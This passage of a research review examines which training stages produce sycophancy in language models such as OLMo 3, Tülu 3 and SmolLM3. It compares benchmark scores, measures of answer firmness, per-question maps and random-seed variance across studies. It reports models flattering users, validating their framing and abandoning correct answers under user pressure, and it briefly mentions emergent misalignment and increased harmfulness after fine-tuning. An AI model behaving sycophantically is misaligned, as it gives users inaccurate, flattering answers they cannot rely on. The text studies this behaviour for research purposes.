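ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in replies to requests for advice, to posts from an online community whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and to statements that rest on an assumption. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. The table gives the percentages, and the ELEPHANT figure is an average of four such measures.

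| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
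| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-optimised checkpoint's and at least 85% of the final model's. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT mostly establish sycophancy, and that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause.

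The ELEPHANT results support this well, since SFT produced almost all of the difference between the base and final models in all three families. The other two benchmarks are harder to summarise with a ratio of scores.

### Share of the score and share of the rise

OLMo 3's score on the Perez benchmark rises from 71.6 for the base model to 79.6 after SFT, 81.8 at the next checkpoint and 93.5 at the final one. The SFT checkpoint's score is 85% of the final score, but the base model's is already 77%, and a model that ignored the user and scored 50 would reach 53%. Dividing by the final score therefore credits SFT with the score the base model already had.

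The score rose by 21.9 points, of which SFT contributed 8.0 (37%), DPO 2.2 (10%) and RLVR 11.7 (53%). On the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to gains near the maximum score, the shares are 25%, 8% and 67%. On both scales, DPO contributed little, as Yang and colleagues say, but most of the increase came after SFT. For Tülu 3 on the same benchmark, SFT contributed 59% of the increase, DPO 34% and RLVR 7%.

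On SycEval, scores did not rise from base to final model, so there was no increase to divide among the training stages. SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint has 125% of the final score only because later steps lowered it. OLMo 3's rate fell during SFT, then rose by 3.3 points at DPO and 4.1 at RLVR, reversing part of the improvement. On a different test of capitulation, Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% at DPO.

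How to interpret the 11.7-point increase at OLMo 3's last stage depends on what that stage rewarded. In Tülu 3's RLVR stage, a program checked the answers, and the Perez score rose by only 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues also call OLMo 3's last stage RLVR, but they don't report its reward, and the name doesn't establish that programs checked every answer. If a language model graded some open-ended answers, the stage contained a preference signal, and the increase could support the explanation that the study rejects. If programs checked every answer, agreement with users rose as a side effect. Researchers can find out from the prompts and rewards that the Allen Institute released for this stage. They would still have to explain why OLMo 3's ELEPHANT score fell slightly during the same stage.

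Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. OLMo 3's ELEPHANT score rose by 4.0 points at DPO. Among replies to posters whom the community had blamed, validation of the poster's feelings rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, and avoidance of direct guidance rose from 65.8% to 83.9%, while acceptance of the poster's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. Of these three measures, the ELEPHANT score includes only validation. DPO evidently changed these replies a good deal, making them gentler and less direct but more likely to question the poster's version of events.

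### Incoherent answers and changing sets of questions

For ELEPHANT, Yang and colleagues kept only the base-model answers that a judge rated coherent and responsive. This filter kept 36% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers to requests for advice, 15% of its answers to the blamed posters and 23% of its answers to statements. For nearly all the later checkpoints, over 90% of answers passed. Filtering raised the base model's average score from 36.9% to 52.9%, which reduced the apparent effect of SFT from 47 points to 31.

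Neither figure is clearly right, for the same reasons as with Qiu and colleagues' filter. The surviving answers may also come from unusually easy posts, which could be checked by scoring the SFT checkpoint only on the posts that the base model answered coherently. The problem affects how much of the behaviour is attributed to pretraining and how much to SFT, but not the estimated effect of preference optimisation, which is calculated without the base model.

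A coherent-looking answer can also be meaningless. In another part of ELEPHANT, the models had only to say whether a blamed poster was at fault. OLMo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of the posters, while SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each model having a fixed preference for one label, whatever the post said. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that pretraining had made OLMo extremely sycophantic and SmolLM3 very harsh.

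SycEval's prompt for base models ended with the objection and then the label "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer is about to change. The chat models saw no such label. This difference may be one reason why the base models have the highest SycEval score in every family.

Most tests of capitulation count only questions that the model first answered correctly, so the set of questions changes as training makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If it abandons 90% of its guesses under pressure and 20% of the answers it knows, its capitulation rate is 39%. If training raises the share of answers it knows to 70%, its capitulation rate falls to 27%, even though it still abandons guesses and known answers at the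 same rates.

Blank and colleagues avoid this by testing only questions that every model answers correctly, but this method selects easier questions and doesn't exclude lucky guesses. A better solution is to measure how firmly the model held each answer.

### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, each with seven or eight billion weights, from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each option's letter at the start of the answer. They presented each question once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

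Let $\hat a$ be the answer the model prefers without any suggestion, $x$ the option that the suggestion names, and $s$ the suggestion. The gap is the lead of $\hat a$ over $x$ in log-odds, and the push is the part of this lead that the suggestion removes:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p(\hat a)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}(s) = \log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s).$$

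A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap, but a push that large doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third option may end up ahead of $x$.

Suppose one model favours its answer by 1.0 in log-odds, and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so its lead becomes −0.5 and it flips. A second model leads by 3.0, and the suggestion pushes it by 2.0, so its lead shrinks to 1.0 and it keeps its answer. The second model looks more resistant if we measure only flip rate, although the suggestion divided its odds by 7.4 and the first model's by only 4.5. With two options, the first model's confidence in its original answer falls from 73% to 38% and the second's from 95% to 73%, so the second model moved more in log-odds but less in percentage points.

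Post-training changed these models in a way that resembles the example. It multiplied their typical lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and the dataset, but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. A larger base model doesn't have as large a lead. In plain text, Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter base model had a lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter post-trained model. Post-trained models flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, but mainly because their leads were larger. A developer who saw only the lower flip rate would think that post-training had made the models less deferential. The larger leads also make the models less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user suggests the right one.

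Yao and colleagues then compared 40 kinds of suggestion, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly the claim was worded. Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others. In general, a professor's claim influenced it more than one from a stranger known to be nearly always wrong, and an insistent user influenced it more than a tentative one. Across five pairs of base and released models, four datasets and ten such comparisons, the difference went in the same direction for both models in a pair in 196 of 200 cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

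Part of this push comes from the mention of an answer rather than from deference to whoever endorses it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it produced between half and all of the push of a professor's claim. In the base models, a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention. That addition grew to between two and four units in the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but barely changed in the Llama 3.1 lineage, including Tülu 3. Pretraining thus seems to produce this ranking of sources, and some post-training recipes greatly strengthen it. Whether the ranking counts as sycophancy is debatable. Giving weight to a professor is reasonable, but the models generally gave even more weight to a user who merely insisted.

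### Objections after the model has answered

Post-training had a different effect on capitulation. After the model answered, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Because this message names no alternative, they could not calculate a push, so they reported how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the original gap to compare checkpoints at similar firmness.

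The base models that could be measured abandoned at most 20% of their answers in almost every group, and close to none in the group held most firmly. The released models abandoned over half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every SFT checkpoint tested already showed the behaviour. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint abandoned answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate grew at each stage. The rate therefore moved in opposite directions after DPO in the two families, as one would expect if the preference data and the starting checkpoint matter as well as the loss.

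When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched answers on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would give up its firmest answers less often. Qwen2.5 Instruct did give up its firmest answers less often, and it resisted the user on them more than its base model did. But Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half the questions at every level of firmness, so post-training isn't the only cause of capitulation.

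These results explain part of the conflict with SycEval, on which base models capitulated most. SycEval's objections always name another answer, and half of its trials measure deference because they put the claim before the question. Its overall score therefore combines the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues trace to different stages. The comparison at equal firmness is better evidence on bare objections, but it includes only three base models. OLMo 2's was excluded because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The comparison also covers only single-letter answers, and a model allowed to explain its answer might defend it more or less strongly.

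### A neutral turn and a planted answer

A model may change its answer in the second turn simply because there is a second turn. Huang and Cai controlled for this with a neutral message: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." They applied the test to 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 checkpoints from the middle of pretraining.

The questions were 240 short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without naming another, or sent the neutral message. For a planted verdict $r$, let $\text{flip}(r,u)$ be the probability that the model's second verdict differs from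 $r$ after the user's message $u$. Capitulation to an opposing opinion is

$$S_{\text{op}} = \tfrac12 \sum_r \big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big].$$

At the end of OLMo 3's first stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral message and about 70% of the time after an opposing opinion. The opinion itself therefore accounted for about 24 percentage points. A test without the neutral message would have counted the full 70% as capitulation.

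The next stage, OLMo 3's mid-training, introduced instruction data. Within 2,000 steps, $S_{\text{op}}$ rose from 24 to 59 points, as the flip rate under opposition rose by about 21 points and the flip rate after the neutral message fell by about 14. The timing suggests that the instruction data caused the change, but the developers also changed the rest of the data mix at that point.

The pattern differed in other families. K2-Horizon, with 3.7 billion weights, already yielded at the first available checkpoint, while Apertus v1, with eight billion, yielded little until SFT raised $S_{\text{op}}$ from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the typical change from base to final model was 11 points, up in some and down in others. Most of them therefore yielded to users before post-training began. This is compatible with the base models' firmness in the study by Yao and colleagues, because those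 models defended their own correct answers against a bare objection, whereas here a model had to defend someone else's verdict against an opinion that named the alternative.

### The amount of yielding and the questions that produce it

Two checkpoints can yield equally often but on different questions. Suppose a checkpoint yields on 400 of 1,000 questions, and after the next training stage it no longer yields on 200 of those but yields on 200 others. The rate is still 40%, but training has changed the outcome for 400 questions.

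Huang and Cai call the effect of pressure on each question a model's item map. To see when the final model's map forms, they tried to predict it from earlier checkpoints. They made one prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure and another that also used its map. Their measure is the share of the remaining error that the map removes,

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the map}}{\text{squared error without the map}},$$

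calculated on questions that they had left out when fitting the prediction. A value near 0 means that the earlier map adds nothing, and 1 means a perfect prediction. Using answers without pressure as the baseline prevents two models from looking alike merely because both are unsure about the same questions.

They also used sibling models, which start from the same base model but go through different post-training. The table shows how well each source predicts the final model's map for opposing opinions.

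| Final model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base models are almost no help in predicting which questions later checkpoints will yield on, even where the base models already yield a great deal. Sibling models, which are trained from the same base, also differ sharply on individual questions. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, both trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base. Maps of where one model yields can still help find the questions on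 which another yields most. Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most, so random selection would have had 20% precision. Using the model's own DPO checkpoint gave 90% precision, and using a sibling gave 50%.

These results complicate the claim that preference optimisation plays a minor role. In Tülu 3 8B, the map changed considerably between SFT and DPO, although DPO raised only one of the three average scores that Yang and colleagues measured. The two studies used different questions, so their findings aren't exactly comparable, but a small change in an average is weak evidence that a stage changed little.

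The table can't show that the DPO loss rearranged the map. Only one stage separates the DPO checkpoint from the final model, so the two would resemble each other anyway, and the preference data was introduced at the same time as the loss. Five OLMo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base provide a contrast. Their base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of their maps across all kinds of pressure, so these runs often preserved much of its pattern. However, they also differed from the routes with SFT in their data and length of training. Huang and Cai therefore claim only to have located the changes, not to have isolated their cause. Their uncertainty estimates cover the choice of questions but not variation between training runs, because the developers released only one run of each recipe.

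### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Once a checkpoint comparison suggests which training stage produced a behaviour, researchers can examine the text used in that stage. Yang and colleagues did this by finding a sycophancy direction in the model's activations, much as Maczan did for disclaimers. The direction is the average difference between the activations when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, over 450 items from the Perez benchmark.

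They tested the direction by adding it to the final models' activations as the models answered 20 prompts from users with misguided beliefs or plans. On a judge's scale from 0 to 100, this raised sycophancy from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 it rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, a difference easily explained by chance, though subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2.

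Yang and colleagues next ran samples of each training dataset through the final model, averaged the activations over each answer and measured how far the result lay along the sycophancy direction. A score of zero is the average for training examples in that model family. SFT and preference data both averaged 0.025 in SmolLM3. The SFT data averaged 0.052 and the preference data 0.066 in OLMo 3, and the averages were 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. SFT also used about 43 times as many examples as preference optimisation in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues argue from these results that most of the sycophantic examples a model is trained on are in the SFT data.

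However, the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect on the weights. SFT makes every given answer more likely, whereas DPO depends on the difference between two answers. If both answers in each pair were equally flattering, the data would score high on average, but DPO would not push the model towards flattery. The relevant measure for DPO is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, which was positive in all three families. The preference data therefore favoured the direction, even though the benchmark scores often did not rise.

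It's also uncertain what the direction represents. Adding a lot of it made models answer "Agree" even when the user's own view called for "Disagree". The top datasets often involved personas and contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful or personal style. Yang and colleagues treat high scores as suggestive, not as proof of cause. The method also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage where OLMo 3's Perez score increased most, because the developers released the prompts and rewards for that stage but not the answers the model wrote during it.

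### SFT answers from preference-tuned models

Many of the models that wrote SFT answers for these pipelines had already gone through preference optimisation. Tülu 3 could therefore have learned to be agreeable by imitating GPT-4o, just as text-davinci-002 may have picked up habits from the models whose samples it imitated. If so, a checkpoint comparison would correctly show the habit appearing during SFT, even though it came partly from the human preferences used to train the imitated model.

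Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this influence. As a first check, they scored a public dataset of human preferences and found that it scored lower on the sycophancy direction than both the SFT and the preference data in all three families. This is weak evidence against such an influence, which depends on how preference training changed the models that wrote the SFT answers, because the check doesn't measure that change.

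Their results support the conclusion that removing the preference stage from these pipelines would probably leave most of the sycophancy in place. They also suggest that developers' choices of training data may cause more of it than users' preferences do. This second claim is harder to defend as long as the SFT answers may reflect another developer's preference training. Researchers could test for this effect by having the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one open model answer the same prompts, then fine-tuning a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. If the copy trained on the DPO checkpoint's answers became more sycophantic than the other, the effects of preference training would have reached it through SFT data alone.

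## Repeated training runs and crossing models with datasets

The experiment just described fine-tunes one copy of a base model on each set of answers. Its result could still mislead, because two copies trained on the same answers with different random seeds would also differ. The seed determines the order of the data, the starting values of any weights added for training and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model samples. A claim about a training recipe is therefore about its average result over many seeds.

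### Why more test questions can't replace more runs

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. One reward counted only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning the model had written first. To measure this dependence after training, they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler in one test and cut it off halfway in another, then subtracted the percentage of decisions changed by the cut from the percentage changed by the filler. Three runs without the bonus gave differences of 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 percentage points, and three runs with it gave 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3.

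In tests across conversations, all six results differed significantly from zero. But a researcher who ran each reward once could have found that the bonus raised dependence by 18 points or lowered it by almost 5, depending on the seeds. The averages over three runs differ by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.4, so there is no good evidence that the bonus worked. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test item, is the unit of evidence for comparing rewards. Testing one set of weights on more conversations gives a more precise figure for those weights but doesn't show how much another run would differ, just as measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times doesn't show how much another patient's would differ.

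Suppose a researcher trains $k$ models with each of two recipes and tests every model on $n$ questions. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a behaviour's true rate across runs of one recipe, and $v$ the variance of a single answer. The difference between the recipes' average rates then has a variance of about

$$\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right).$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of at least $3\sqrt{2} = 4.2$ points, even with unlimited questions, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Four runs per recipe lower this minimum to 2.1. With 500 questions and $v = 0.25$, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no behaviour, the full standard error for single runs is 5.3 points. Using 5,000 questions lowers it only to 4.4, while keeping 500 questions and training four models per recipe lowers it to 2.6.

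A 5-point gap is borderline even with four runs per recipe and unlimited questions. It is 2.4 standard errors, which would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 if the researcher already knew $\sigma$. Estimating $\sigma$ from the same eight runs raises the threshold to 2.45, which the gap narrowly misses.

To plan an experiment, researchers can estimate how many runs per recipe they need to detect a true difference $\Delta$:

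$$k \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a $\sigma$ of about 5 points for its own reinforcement-learning runs. At that value, detecting a 5-point gain requires 16 runs, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. $\sigma$ must be estimated from independent runs, because the spread between successive checkpoints of one run, or between test questions, does not measure how much results vary from run to run.

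### How much runs of one recipe differ

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they attributed disappointing accuracy to their training text, and they built five more corpora to fix it. Then they trained one SFT configuration three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting. Given the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points. That was more than they had the resources to run.

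The weak run looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. It failed to answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Three runs can't show how often such failures happen, and they give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Even if runs followed a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 4.4 would be compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 28. But all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so a recipe can have an erratic effect on one behaviour and a very consistent effect on another.

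Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide estimates for expressed opinions, which are closer to sycophancy than accuracy is. They trained three base models on American survey questions, using 11 mixtures of answers typical of Democrats and Republicans. The score is the share of answers matching the Democratic majority, out of all answers matching either party's majority. The table gives typical standard deviations across three seeds, in percentage points.

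| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO to SFT reduced the variation in all three models, while adding GRPO roughly doubled it in Qwen3 and nearly tripled it in OLMo 2. Liu and colleagues point out that changing the seed in GRPO also changes the answers the model generates, and therefore the rewards it receives.

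Studies of accuracy after reinforcement learning often find less variation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0 points across three nearly identical runs of a coding agent. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which also trained models to write code, reports at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 for models with seven billion. The variation also depends on the starting checkpoint. When *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same GRPO recipe to two checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images, the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.19 and 1.08 points.

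The seed can affect how harmful a model becomes after fine-tuning, or whether a harmful behaviour appears at all. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful, but the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly outside that task. The misalignment appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

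### Cross-tuning

Repeated training runs show how much of a difference could be due to chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced cross-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune each of several pretrained models on each of several datasets to find out whether a behaviour comes from the starting model or the fine-tuning data. This produces a grid of models, and the sibling models that Huang and Cai compared would form one row of it.

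Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences a judgement. Their causal graph includes pretraining, fine-tuning data and training randomness as possible causes. It distinguishes the observed bias in a model's answers from a "latent bias", a hypothetical internal tendency. They assume that pretraining acts mainly on the latent bias and randomness only on the observed one. Fine-tuning data might create a bias or bring out a latent one.

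Itzhak and colleagues chose two models whose developers had published the fine-tuning data and whose tuned versions showed opposite biases. OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations. T5-11B, a Google model, was fine-tuned on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each pretrained model on each dataset with three seeds, giving 12 runs.

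They tested each model for 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a prompt. In the anchoring test, both versions ask a manager how much of a resource to allocate, but one first asks whether he intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference in answers gives a score between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no systematic bias. A model's 32 scores form its bias vector. A finer version of the vector has 6,000 entries, one for each of 200 scenarios in 30 of the tests.

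Next, they grouped the vectors by pretrained model and by dataset to see which grouping put similar vectors together. One measure, the silhouette score, compares each model's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. It is near 0 when the groups overlap heavily and 1 when they are perfectly separate. They repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had trained from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. For comparison, they also grouped the models at random and with K-means, an algorithm that finds clusters without using information about how the models were trained.

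| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits better than grouping by dataset in every column, and at least as well as K-means. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But all the fit scores are low. With 32 scores per model, models with different pretraining were on average only 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining.

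### How much the seeds matter

Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the average standard deviation of a bias score between training runs was 0.08 to 0.13. Itzhak and colleagues describe this effect of randomness as "a small degree of variability", but it is large relative to the many scores near 0.1. Three training runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 gave scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test varied by about one point.

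In the published scores for the 12 runs, the pretrained model accounts for about 20% of the variance in the bias vectors, the dataset for 13%, their interaction for 11% and the seed for the remaining 56%. Chance alone would give each of the first three about 7%. Subtracting that leaves the pretrained model with about twice the dataset's share. This supports the ranking that Itzhak and colleagues report, but if they had trained only one model per combination, variation between seeds would have hidden much of the pattern.

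The average also conceals differences between biases. The table gives mean scores over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, clearly varies with the pretrained model. So does belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Belief bias was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs. Loss aversion seems to vary with the dataset instead, although one or two of the 32 biases might show such a pattern by chance.

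A larger crossed design can have the same problem with seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) crossed eight models with 13 datasets but did only one training run for each of the 104 combinations. Averaging over many combinations reduces seed noise in the overall effect of a model or dataset. But if one combination gives an unusual result, a single run can't show whether the combination or the seed is responsible.

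### Whether pretraining is the main source

Pretraining can explain why the tuned models differ even if their biases required fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 on belief bias for valid arguments before fine-tuning, and −0.32 and 0.50 after their developers' own fine-tuning. By the counterfactual standard used for training stages, fine-tuning caused these biases, and the pretrained model influenced their direction. A latent bias from pretraining would explain this influence, but so would some other property that makes the models respond differently to the same training.

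OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining objective. T5 processes the prompt with one part of its network and generates the answer with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both. In this comparison, "pretraining" therefore covers every difference between the starting models. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one architecture on different texts, which would separate these influences, but judged it too expensive.

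To save computation, they also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models gained at least 85% as much general knowledge from fine-tuning as the developers' versions did, but the biases matched less well. Averaged over seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the developers' versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The developers' tuned T5 scored 0.90 on in-group bias and 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 on each. These shortcuts may have weakened the influence of the data. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on a small Qwen3 model, full fine-tuning exaggerated the imbalance in the data more than LoRA did.

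The Llama 2 and Mistral models avoid both problems, since they have similar architectures and their makers fine-tuned all the weights. However, one group made all three Mistral models and two other groups made the Llama 2 models, so a difference in training recipe would look like a difference in pretraining. There are also only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

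*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the starting model matters. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma models, two families with similar architectures, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama reward models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma reward models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted with each of two preference datasets. If developers trained chat models against these reward models, the reward would carry a preference inherited from pretraining.

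The share of a behaviour that researchers attribute to data depends on how much the datasets differ. Tulu-2 and Flan differ greatly in format, but nobody designed them to teach opposite cognitive biases. As Liu and colleagues shifted the SFT data from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones, Llama 3.1's score on reworded versions of the training questions rose from 0.00 to 0.99, so the data could determine almost the whole result. Cross-tuning on two datasets with equal amounts of flattery would attribute differences in sycophancy mostly to the starting models, even if flattering data had a large effect.

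### Why cross-tuning can't test the objective

Cross-tuning can separate the effect of the dataset from that of the starting model, for the models and datasets included. It can't show whether the training objective caused a bias, because Itzhak and colleagues used the same objective, imitation, in all 12 runs. If imitation encouraged some bias, it would do so in every run and wouldn't contribute to the differences between runs.

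Liu and colleagues also varied the training method, crossing their three base models and 11 mixtures with the five training sequences in the table of seed variation. Most of the models took sides more strongly than their data did, and this exaggeration depended more on the training sequence than on the starting model. The exaggeration was smallest after sequences ending in GRPO. But each method also turned the survey answers into a different kind of training signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Blank and colleagues came closer to isolating it by applying several preference objectives to the same SFT checkpoint and preference data.

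## Fine-tuning on controlled preference data

Researchers who suspect that preference data made a model sycophantic can change the data and retrain. Ideally, every run starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same prompts, loss and settings, so that only the chosen and rejected answers differ. If the resulting models differ by more than random seeds would explain, the change in the answers must have caused the difference.

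This design can show that a feature of the data is sufficient to produce a behaviour, or that the feature helped cause the behaviour in a particular model. Adding a feature, such as flattery in the chosen answers, can show that it is sufficient to make a model flatter. It doesn't show why a released model flatters, because the developer's data may have contained little or none of that feature. To find that out, researchers have to remove or reverse the suspected feature in the developer's data and repeat the training stage. If the behaviour largely disappears, the feature helped cause it in that pipeline. If the behaviour remains, the feature could still be sufficient, since something else in the data may produce the same behaviour.

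### How a small difference between answers becomes a large change

Preference training can push a model's behaviour far beyond anything in the data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using an easily counted feature, the bold section headings in an answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with a fixed number of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

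| Training | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

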